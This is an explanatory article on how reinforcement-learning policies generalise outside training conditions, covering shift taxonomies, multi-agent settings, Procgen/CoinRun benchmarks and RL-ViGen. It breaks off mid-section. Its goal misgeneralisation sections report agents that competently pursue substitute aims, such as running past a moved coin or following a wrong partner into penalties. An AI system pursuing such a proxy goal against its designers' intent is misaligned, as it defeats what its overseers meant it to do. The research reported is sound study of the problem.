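# How reinforcement-learning policies behave outside their training conditions, alone and among other agents

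## What changes when a trained policy is tested outside its training conditions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, called the agent, takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The result is a policy, a rule the agent uses to pick actions from what it observes. Today the policy is usually a neural network. Researchers have trained policies that play Atari games and StarCraft II, steer balloons through the stratosphere, and race cars.

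Most of these successes depended on a very accurate simulator, and policies tend to run into trouble outside it. Biedenkapp (2026) writes in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* that trained agents typically do not transfer even to settings slightly different from the ones they learned in. These failures can have very different causes. A robot vacuum cleaner may start bumping into chairs because its lens is dirty, because the carpet is thicker than any in the simulator, or because someone has put a second robot in the room. The vocabulary for distinguishing such cases comes mostly from the mathematics of decision processes.

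### States, actions and return

A Markov decision process is the standard description of an agent alone in its world. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for where an episode (one full run of the task) begins, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. For the vacuum cleaner, the state would include its position, its battery charge, the furniture and the dirt.

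A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of rewards with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately and as 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

Real agents rarely observe the whole state. A robot vacuum cleaner's camera image, for example, leaves out whatever is behind the sofa. Under such partial observability, the policy has to work from an observation o, which an observation mechanism p(o | s) produces from the state s. Many policies take in a history of observations instead of only the latest one, because an earlier image may have shown what is now hidden.

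### Five places where a change can enter

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split a single step of this interaction into five factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

The order follows events. The world is in a state, the state produces an observation, the policy produces an action, the world moves on, and a reward follows. Each factor is a place where test conditions can depart from training conditions:

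- Initial state, p(s₀). The owner moves the charging dock from the hall to the bedroom, so every run begins somewhere else.
- Observation mechanism, p(o | s). Grease on the lens blurs the image of a room that is otherwise the same.
- Policy implementation, p(a | s, o). The manufacturer rounds off the network's numbers to fit a cheaper chip, and some close decisions now fall the other way.
- Transition dynamics, p(s′ | s, a). On a thick carpet the same motor command carries the robot half as far.
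- Reward, p(r | s, a, s′). The owner used to care only about dust and now also minds the noise.

The state factor counts as a separate component only at the start of an episode, because every later state results from the transition before it. Learning changes which actions an agent takes, but Wibowo and colleagues do not count that as a shift in the policy factor. They reserve this third component for changes in the machinery that turns a given set of learned weights into actions. Random disturbance of the motors belongs under dynamics, because a stands for the action the policy picked, before anything interfered with it. In a test with frozen weights, a change in reward affects only the robot's score and not how it drives, unless the policy receives the reward or the goal as an input.

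Looking at the agent's inputs is not always enough to detect a shift. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the true side. In the new conditions, the agent starts on the right in 70% of episodes, but its camera now swaps left and right, so most images still place it on the left.

| Agent's true side | Side on camera | Probability before | Probability after |
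|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.7 | 0 |
| left | right | 0 | 0.3 |
| right | left | 0 | 0.7 |
| right | right | 0.3 | 0 |

The camera shows "left" 70% of the time both before and after the shift, because the changes to the initial state and the observation mechanism cancel out in the observations. An engineer who monitored only the images would find nothing wrong, although the agent now has its position backwards in every episode. The change becomes visible when the agent moves and the picture moves in the wrong direction. Wibowo and colleagues define a shift by the joint distribution of states and observations because the two effects cannot cancel there.

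### Before, during or after learning

In a zero-shot test, engineers finish training a policy, freeze its weights and put it into new conditions without practice. A policy with memory can still adjust its behavior during the test. For example, a robot on thick carpet for the first time may detect that it is moving slowly and drive harder for the rest of the run. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, allow this as long as it happens within one episode.

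When the environment changes while an agent is still learning, the problem is usually called non-stationarity, and the main quantities of interest are how far performance falls and how quickly it recovers. In the Gridworld experiments of Wibowo and colleagues, agents continue to learn after a change, so the results do not carry over directly to a policy with frozen weights, which cannot recover through further learning.

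Researchers also use the term distributional shift when a policy learns from a fixed log of somebody else's behaviour. If the log comes from very cautious drivers, for example, the policy may come to favour a manoeuvre they almost never tried, and its estimate of what happens next is then close to a guess. It can fail even on the same roads, in the same car, with the same camera. Wibowo and colleagues treat this as a gap in the data's coverage rather than a shift, because no component of the interaction has changed.

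### Training contexts and test contexts

To predict how the cleaner will do in a thousand unfamiliar flats, a manufacturer needs a way to describe a whole family of environments. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) describes such a family as a set of decision processes that share the same states and actions. A context c, fixed for the length of an episode, determines which process applies, and each process has its own transition function, reward and initial states. The paper's examples are website visitors, whose behaviour depends on age and location, and diabetes patients, whose blood sugar changes differently depending on age and sex.

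Kirk and colleagues build their survey on this model and let the context set the observation mechanism as well. A context can be a list of physical settings, or just the random seed from which a program generates a game level. The experimenter chooses a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. The policy learns in the former, and its test score is its average return over the latter. (The shorter name "contextual decision process" is best avoided. In *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016) it stands for a different model, in which the context is whatever the agent observes at each step.)

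A test context can be new to a policy and still come from the training distribution. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) uses physical contexts such as the length of a pendulum or the mass of a walking robot's torso. For example, a policy might learn to swing up pendulums with lengths drawn at random between 0.5 and 1 metre. A test at 0.73 metres may use a length that never came up in training, but it comes from the same distribution. Only a test outside that range, such as one at 1.5 metres, is out-of-distribution (OOD). Good results at 0.73 metres show that the policy did not simply memorise its training cases, but they are weak evidence of how it will perform at 1.5 metres.

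When two factors vary, there is a case between interpolation and extrapolation, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. If training pairs short pendulums with weak gravity and long ones with strong gravity, a short pendulum under strong gravity is a new combination of familiar values. Papers use these terms loosely. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) divides its tests into in-distribution and out-of-distribution contexts, and treats the first as interpolation and the second as extrapolation. The two distinctions can differ. For example, a policy trained only on pendulums of exactly 0.5 and 1 metre interpolates when tested at 0.75 metres, but that length is outside its training distribution.

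Whether the agent can observe the context limits what any training method can achieve. Biedenkapp gives a toy example in which the context and the action can each be 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If both contexts are equally common and the agent has no information about which one applies, every policy averages 0.5 on a single choice, and neither more training nor more varied training can raise that. A policy that receives the context as an input can score 1 every time.

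Contexts and the five components are two ways of describing the same changes, but they don't match exactly. For a self-driving car, Kirk and colleagues assign a new location to the initial state, a new road surface to the transition function, a new destination to the reward, and weather and lighting to the observation function. Wibowo and colleagues count weather that stays fixed for an episode as part of the initial state, because they regard the look of the scene as a property of the world, and they reserve the observation mechanism for the camera itself. Both choices are valid, but "robust to observation shift" can therefore refer to different experiments in different papers, so the physical change is more informative than the label. The contextual model can't represent a change of policy implementation, because the context describes the world and not the chip that runs the policy.

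Biedenkapp's main objection to the model is that it keeps the context fixed during a run. A robot's battery drains as it runs, partly because of how the robot drives, and the surface changes if the robot steps off the pavement onto grass. One can move such variables into the state, but then they are no longer part of a fixed context that the experimenter sets in advance.

### When the world contains other agents

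The discussion so far has not allowed for other agents. Littman pointed out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) that a Markov decision process can include other agents only as part of the environment, so their behaviour has to be fixed. A Markov game removes this restriction. It has a set of agents, a set of states, and an action set and a reward function for each agent. The agents act at the same time, and the transition function depends on all their actions: P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ). With one agent, a Markov game is an ordinary Markov decision process.

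Once the other agents' policies are fixed, they can go back into the environment, and the step is exact. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states it as a proposition. Write aᵢ for the action of agent i, a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone else and π₋ᵢ for the policies that produce them. Agent i then faces a single-agent process with the transition function

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

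where the sum runs over every combination a₋ᵢ of the others' actions. It is a weighted average: take what would happen for each thing the others might do, and weight it by how often they do it. The best policy in this averaged world is the agent's best response to those particular co-players.

Suppose a robot and a partner have to get a box onto a shelf. The robot can lift the box or fetch a trolley, and the partner can lift or wait. The two middle columns of the table give the chance of success for each pair of actions. These chances depend only on the physics of the task, so they are the same in training and testing. In training the partner lifts 80% of the time, but at test time a different partner lifts only 25% of the time.

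| Robot's action | Partner lifts | Partner waits | Success with training partner | Success with test partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.375 |
| Fetch trolley | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.575 |

Lifting succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 in training and 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375 in the test. The robot's success rate roughly halves even though the box, the shelf and its own motors are unchanged. Lifting was the right action to learn in training, but using the trolley is better in the test. An engineer with a log of only the robot's actions and the box's position could not tell whether the partner was helping less or the box had become heavier.

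Averaging over the other agents' actions makes them part of one agent's environment, and in this sense a co-player shift is a dynamics shift for that agent. Rewards must be averaged in the same way, because they may depend directly on what the others do, so a new partner can change the rewards as well as the dynamics. The others' memory also matters. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A tit-for-tat player copies its opponent's last move. Garrido-Merchán models playing against it as a decision process with two states, one for each move that tit-for-tat is about to make. With γ = 0.6, the best policy alternates between defecting and cooperating, for a return of 7.81 against 7.5 for steady cooperation. With γ = 0.8, steady cooperation is better, returning 15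 against 13.9. The agent can track tit-for-tat's memory because it consists of the agent's own last move. When an agent can't track the other player's memory, the averaged environment is only partially observable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) accordingly treats the partner's policy as a hidden part of the state.

Co-players that keep learning can't be treated as a fixed part of the environment. Each agent's transition function changes as the others learn, even if the environment's physics stay the same, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. This happens in most multi-agent training, but an experimenter can avoid it during a test by holding every agent's policy fixed.

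Unlike a surface such as carpet, a frozen co-player can be trained beforehand to exploit the policy under test. Littman tested the effect of such training in a toy soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Two of the players learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action and then takes the best one. Both won more than 99% of their games against an opponent that moved at random. Littman then froze each player and trained a challenger to beat it. The Q-learning players won no games against these challengers, so their results against the random opponent were no guide to how they would do against a trained one. They lost because their play was deterministic, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. Two players trained with minimax-Q, a variant that prepares for the worst opponent and can randomise its moves, won 35% and 37.5% of games against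 their own challengers.

Kirk and colleagues leave multi-agent work out of their survey because multi-agent methods explicitly use the fact that the variation comes from other agents, although they accept that co-players could in principle count as part of the dynamics.

### Measuring the loss

The generalisation gap is the policy's average return in the training contexts minus its average return in the test contexts. Relative loss expresses the gap as a percentage of the training return:

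relative loss = (training return − test return) ÷ training return × 100%

Percentages make it easier to compare tasks with very different score scales, but they can mislead. Suppose two policies are scored from 0 to 100 on the same task. Policy A scores 90 in training and 63 in the test, a gap of 27 and a relative loss of 30%. Policy B scores 20 and then 18, a gap of 2 and a relative loss of 10%. B is more robust by either measure, but A is the better choice for deployment because its test score is more than three times as high. Kirk and colleagues note that even a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. They recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement, for instance to distinguish two methods with similar test scores. Wibowo and colleagues print raw scores next to their percentages because percentages alone can mislead.

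Relative loss also depends on where the scale's zero is. Adding 100 points to every score above reduces A's relative loss from 30% to about 14%, although its behaviour and its gap don't change. If the training return is zero or negative, the percentage is meaningless. Success rates and win rates mostly avoid this problem because they have a natural zero.

Neither measure separates the loss caused by a policy's failure to adapt from the loss caused by a harder test. In the box example, the robot's success rate falls from 0.76 to 0.375, a gap of 0.385 and a relative loss of about 51%. With the lazier partner, even the best available action has a success rate of only 0.575, so 0.185 of the gap comes from having a worse partner, and no policy could have avoided it. The remaining 0.2 comes from the robot continuing to lift when it should have gone for the trolley.

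## CoinRun: unseen levels and a moved coin

CoinRun is a simple platform game that researchers at OpenAI built to measure how well a policy handles levels it has never played. The character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right, with monsters and other obstacles in between. The episode ends when the character touches an obstacle, reaches the coin, or 1,000 steps pass. Reaching the coin is the only source of reward. The policy sees a small colour image centred on the character.

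A program generates each level from a seed, a number that always produces the same level. This makes it easy to separate training and test levels, for example by training on seeds 0 to 499 and testing on the rest. The same generator produces both sets, so the test levels are new to the policy but come from the same distribution as the training levels. An out-of-distribution test requires changing the generator, for example by moving the coin.

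### Training levels and test success

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, where each agent saw about two million. Every agent trained for 256 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy, and was then tested zero-shot on new levels. The researchers compared two image-processing networks, a small one from early Atari research and a deeper one from a training system called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved and the generalisation gap in percentage points.

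| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: test | Gap | Deeper network: training | Deeper network: test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
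| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly every training level but failed on a third of the new ones. With 500, the deeper network's success rate on new levels was ten points higher than the small network's, and with 4,000 it did almost as well on new levels as on training levels. The small network needed 16,000 levels to come that close, partly because it got worse at the training levels. As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 16,000, its success rate rose by 21 points on new levels and fell by 10 on training levels.

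Other games needed far more levels. In a maze game where the agent sees only the cells around it, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. At 16,000 mazes the gap was still about 12 points, and it fell below one point only at 64,000.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried several standard remedies for overfitting, using 500 levels. They penalised large network weights (L2 regularisation), switched off random parts of the network during training (dropout), rescaled its internal signals (batch normalisation), and painted coloured rectangles over parts of the image (data augmentation). Each of these raised test performance. Combining augmentation, batch normalisation and the weight penalty did only slightly better than the best of them alone, which suggests that they all address much the same problem. An even larger network also helped, but further increases in size brought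 smaller gains. Randomness in the agent's actions helped most, whether it came from replacing some of its choices with random ones or from a bonus for keeping its policy unpredictable.

The team then extended the approach to sixteen games, including CoinRun, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). This suite, Procgen, became the usual test of generalisation to unseen levels. Under the standard protocol, researchers train agents on 500 levels in hard mode, or on 200 in easy mode if they have less computing power. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 training levels to perform as well on unseen levels as on those they had trained on. Networks with more channels per layer again generalised better.

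One experiment in that paper imitated the way Atari games had long served as benchmarks. Agents played a fixed sequence of levels, advancing each time they finished one. In most games they became competent over the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### Procgen in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the 200-level protocol, and the gap between training and test performance persists. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as significant for algorithms such as PPO in all of the games.

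Recent papers train their policies on such different data that it is hard to name a best score. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) keeps the usual setup, in which an agent trains on levels 0 to 199 and is tested on an unlimited stream of levels from 200 onwards. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) instead trains a world model, a network that imitates the game, on a million recorded steps per game. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) trains policies to copy 4,000 demonstrated playthroughs. It names Maze and Heist as the hardest Procgen games for generalisation and notes that, with one exception, earlier methods had barely done better than a random walk.

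A random player is also a useful baseline. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared trained agents with a random player on the same levels. The agents were trained for only eight million steps instead of the usual 25 million, so their scores don't show how well the best current methods can do. On new CoinRun levels, they averaged 5.72 out of 10, and the random player averaged 3.28. The generalisation gap was only 0.02, which by itself would suggest almost perfect generalisation, but the agents missed the coin in roughly two levels out of five.

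Heist is a maze game with locks and keys that gives a reward of 10 for a solved level and 0 otherwise. Keshari trained agents on 200 Heist levels for 25 million steps, and also varied the number of games they played in parallel. The agents scored 6.94 on their training levels, where random play scored 3.54. On new levels they scored 3.00, no better than random play at 3.15.

Keshari found that test scores can also depend on how the tester turns a policy into actions. A tester can draw each action from the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one. On new levels of the game Miner, the same trained networks scored 5.93 when he drew actions and 0.60 when he always took the most probable one, while random play scored 1.17. Of the twelve published Procgen codebases he examined, eleven test on held-out levels. All eleven draw actions from the policy's probabilities when testing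 agents trained with PPO and similar methods, and nine do so without an explicit choice in the testing code.

### Why new levels from the same generator are hard

In image recognition, a network that does well on enough training pictures will usually do well on new pictures from the same source. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) that reinforcement learning is different because an agent acts repeatedly within one level. The best behaviour in a familiar level can work poorly in an unfamiliar one.

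Suppose every level of a game has two doors, and only one opens. A pattern on the wall shows which, but the rule linking patterns to doors is too complicated to learn from 200 levels. The first door is the right one in 70% of levels. During training, the policy memorises the 200 patterns and opens the correct door every time. In a new level it doesn't recognise the pattern, so it defaults to the first door. If that door is locked, the screen hasn't changed, so the policy keeps trying the same door until time runs out.

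| Behaviour in a new level | Success within one try | Within two tries | With unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always try the first door | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Pick a door at random each time | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Try the first door, then switch | 70% | 100% | 100% |

Switching after a failure solves every level, in 1.3 tries on average. But the training score does not favour this strategy, because the memorised answer is always right on the training levels. The agent never meets a locked door there, so a policy that would switch scores the same as one that would not.

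Ghosh and colleagues express this with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). What the agent cannot observe here is which game it is really in. Its training data D leave several possible worlds M open, each with some probability P(M | D). If the prior beliefs behind those probabilities are correct, a policy π has an expected test return of

J(π) = E[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M | D)

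where J_M(π) is its return in world M. In the new level above there are two possible worlds, one for each door. Retrying the first door earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and switching earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1. Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic POMDP, because what hides the right door is the agent's limited knowledge. The wall shows the answer to anyone who can read it.

One test of the idea was a guessing game with pictures of clothing. An agent had to name the item and could keep guessing until it was right, losing a point for every wrong answer. An agent trained with deep Q-learning kept repeating the same wrong answer on pictures it misread. A version that tried its guesses in order of confidence did much better on new pictures, although the two performed equally well in training.

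This also suggests why randomness helped so much in CoinRun. A policy that sees only the current image and always takes its top action can get stuck permanently, whereas one that samples its actions will eventually try a different one. Keshari offers a similar explanation for the Miner result, though he did not isolate the cause. The explanation also fits the blindfolded experts, who had to search because they could not see all the information about the task. A policy that learns to search from their demonstrations can do the same in an unfamiliar maze.

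The correct P(M | D) for a game like Heist is unknown, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble of policies. They report significant gains over standard methods on several Procgen games.

A policy can also fail because it relied on a coincidence, such as the position of the coin in CoinRun. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) built a cross-shaped grid with four training tasks, each with its own starting arm and background colour. Along the shortest routes to the centre, the colour perfectly predicts which way to go. An agent trained with PPO failed when the background was a new colour. Their method, also called Explore-Go, begins each episode with a period of pure exploration, so the agent learns from more places on the grid and sees every colour paired with every direction. Agents trained this way coped with new colours.

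### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels, far more than Cobbe and colleagues had needed to close the gap. The coin was always next to the wall at the right end. For the test, they moved it to a random place the character could reach. Only the initial state of the level differed, while the physics, obstacles and reward stayed the same.

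The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

An agent running right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the success rate means little without a baseline. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it less often than that, which suggests that seeing the coin had some influence on their behaviour. When they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents ran past it roughly a third as often as before, and randomising more levels reduced the rate further.

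Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in CoinRun and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected 59.13% of the coins, while a script that only moved and jumped to the right collected 55.50%. The 3.63-percentage-point difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind got the same result with a different training algorithm. Their agent earned nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible. They also found that spreading the training coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to teach the agent that the coin and the end of the level are different things, so it could find coins anywhere.

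"Reach the end of the level" is still only a guess at what the original agents were doing, because they might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and walked straight through every time, so moving right is the better description. PPO also trains a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest at the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The same network had therefore learned to move right while associating reward with the wall, two different substitutes for the coin.

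### Losing competence and pursuing something else

On new Heist levels, the agents did no better than random button-pressing. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin also scored badly, but they played well while pursuing a goal that no longer earned a reward. Langosco and colleagues call the first a failure of capability generalisation and the second goal misgeneralisation. For goal misgeneralisation, Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of doing the intended task under the new conditions.

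One agent that Shah and colleagues studied showed both failures. It had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in the right order, which it could learn by following a partner that visited them correctly. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, although its observations included those penalties. It did far worse than an agent acting at random. A stuck agent scores around zero in that world, but an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can score well below zero.

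To judge from behaviour alone whether an agent has an aim, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path τ. The path has probability p_agt(τ) under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward function, and p_dev(τ) under a mixture of "devices" that react to what is in front of them by fixed rules. They define goal misgeneralisation as low test reward combined with a p_agt(τ) that is, on average, greater than p_dev(τ). They tried the method on a small grid with paths they had constructed. It gave a 99.99% probability of "agent" to a walker that headed reliably for the goal's old position, and about 7% to one that wandered at random after a change of starting point. The calculation is intractable for a game as large as CoinRun, so the judgement there rests on experiments like the permeable wall.

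### Did the reward ever settle the aim?

A sceptic could say that the CoinRun agents did nothing wrong. The designers wanted them to reach the coin, but in every training level, reaching the right end earned the same reward, so nothing in training showed that the coin was the goal.

This is correct as an account of the original experiment. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the link from state to reward was underspecified, and that failure was unavoidable unless the network happened to favour the intended rule. The problem is even clearer in another of their experiments, where they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, and nothing in its training makes the red line the right answer.

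Agents can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward distinguishes it from the right one. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner. Going to the corner was then no longer a perfect strategy, but the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

Shah and colleagues found something similar in a grid world where apples earn a point and collisions with monsters lose one. Shields earn nothing, but a collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The researchers trained an agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, it kept gathering shields at the expense of apples, even though its training rewards had distinguished the two by giving points for apples and never for shields.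 Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how often training levels must distinguish the real aim from a substitute for an agent to learn the real one. They built three maze games with a substitute aim, such as going to a corner that usually contains the cheese, and varied the share of training levels in which the two aims require different behaviour. With domain randomisation, which here means drawing levels from a fixed mixture, agents in two of the games pursued the substitute until this share reached around 10%. In the third game, about 1% was enough.

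Their first theorem explains how this can happen. If the cheese is worth 1 point and lies outside the corner in 1% of levels, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 points of it, it may produce the corner policy. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Which policy training produces depends on which ones are easy for the network to learn.

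The failures have two causes, which need different remedies. When the coin never moves during training, the sceptic is right that the reward doesn't determine whether the agent should aim for the coin or the end of the level. When the coin sometimes moves, the reward does distinguish the two aims, but the agent loses too little reward by following the wrong one for training to correct it.

### Unlabelled levels and worst-case training

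If the training reward fits several aims, one option is to list them and ask a person which one is intended. Armstrong and colleagues do this with ACE, an algorithm owned by the company Aligned AI. Their agent first trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. It then recorded its first 50 steps in each of 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward information. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right end of the level. A person looked at an example image for each and chose the one for getting the coin.

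The agent then practised for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward, and collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels. A version that received no human answer and used the average of the two candidate functions reached 65.42%. Both clearly beat the standard agent's 59.13%, but the scores are not directly comparable because the standard agent had not practised on levels with moved coins. The ACE algorithm is proprietary, so the company's own results are hard for others to check.

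If distinguishing levels exist but are rare, training can seek them out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible return in a level θ:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V is expected return and the maximum runs over all policies π′. Ordinary training maximises average return over a fixed mixture of levels, whereas minimax-regret training minimises regret when an adversary chooses the levels. If the policy always went to the corner, the adversary would pick only levels with the cheese elsewhere. The loss would then rise from 0.01 to as much as a full point, so training strongly favours policies that avoid it. Their second theorem shows that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of the available levels.

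Practical versions of the adversary have to estimate regret and search for levels where it is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two. The simpler one stores high-regret levels and replays them, and the other, ACCEL, also makes small edits to the stored levels. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods taught the agent the right aim when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while domain randomisation failed. ACCEL did best when given the true maximum return of each level. It then worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

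That information is rarely available outside a toy game. Without it, the adversary used the agent's best score so far in a level as the maximum. This worked badly in a game about collecting keys to open chests, because agents rarely reach a high score by chance in the levels that matter. The adversary underestimated the regret in those levels, and ACCEL did worse than plain domain randomisation.

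The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels and that the training system can produce them. When no training level was distinguishing, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create one. In CoinRun, the edits would have to be able to move the coin.

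## RL-ViGen: changed colours, lighting, cameras and robot bodies

*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) mostly kept the task the same and changed how it looks, whereas the CoinRun tests changed the layout of a level or the position of the coin. The benchmark covers five kinds of simulated task: a many-jointed robot hand (Adroit), robot arms at a table (Robosuite), driving (CARLA), indoor navigation (Habitat) and walking robots (DeepMind Control). The policies work from images of 84 by 84 pixels.

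RL-ViGen trains each policy in a single fixed scene, then tests it zero-shot with new colours, a video playing in the background, different lighting, a moved camera, another road layout or another robot arm. Because training covers only one scene, all of these tests are out-of-distribution.

Yuan and colleagues put the competing methods into one codebase, because small differences in implementation can change the results:

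- DrQ-v2 shifts each training image slightly in a random direction. DrQ is its predecessor.
- CURL also trains the network to recognise when two altered images come from the same original.
- SVEA alters training images heavily but calculates its learning targets from unaltered ones.
- SRM splits an image into spatial frequencies, from broad patches to fine detail, and replaces a random selection of them with noise.
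- PIE-G takes its first layers from a network trained to recognise photographs in the ImageNet collection. *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced the method, uses features from the second layer of an 18-layer network.
- SGQN finds the pixels that most affect the policy's estimate of future reward and trains the network to rely on those.
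- VRL3 was the leading method for the hand tasks. It normally begins with ImageNet pretraining and human demonstrations, but Yuan and colleagues left out both stages, so their version learns only by practice.

On the hand tasks, the researchers rebuilt the other methods on top of VRL3, so the comparison there shows roughly what each addition contributes.

### Losses on the hand tasks

Wibowo and colleagues calculated relative losses from the published scores. The table gives success rates in percent, with the relative loss in brackets.

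| Method | Training | New colours, easy | New colours, hard | Moved camera, easy | Moved camera, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 (100%) | 0 (100%) | 61 (32%) | 22 (76%) |
| CURL | 86 | 0.5 (99%) | 0.6 (99%) | 61 (29%) | 23 (73%) |
| SVEA | 51 | 42 (18%) | 23 (55%) | 42 (18%) | 9.9 (81%) |
| SRM | 67 | 59 (12%) | 37 (45%) | 61 (9%) | 13 (81%) |
| PIE-G | 86 | 65 (24%) | 60 (30%) | 71 (17%) | 16 (81%) |
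| SGQN | 89 | 62 (30%) | 32 (64%) | 73 (18%) | 51 (43%) |

VRL3 never succeeded with new colours but scored 61% after an easy camera change. PIE-G lost 30% under hard colour changes and 81% under hard camera changes. SGQN lost less under the hard camera change than under the hard colour change.

The percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues had to read the training scores off published learning curves, averaging the last tenth of training. In CARLA's easy weather test, for example, SVEA has a relative loss of −8% because its test score of 98 is above its estimated training score of 90. Differences of a few percentage points therefore mean little, but errors in reading the curves could not explain the difference between 30% and 81%.

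### What the image encoder learns

The first part of each network, an image encoder f, turns an image o into a list of numbers called features. A second part, Q(f(o), a), uses the features to estimate the return from taking action a. Training adjusts both parts until the estimates are accurate on the images the agent sees, which all come from one scene.

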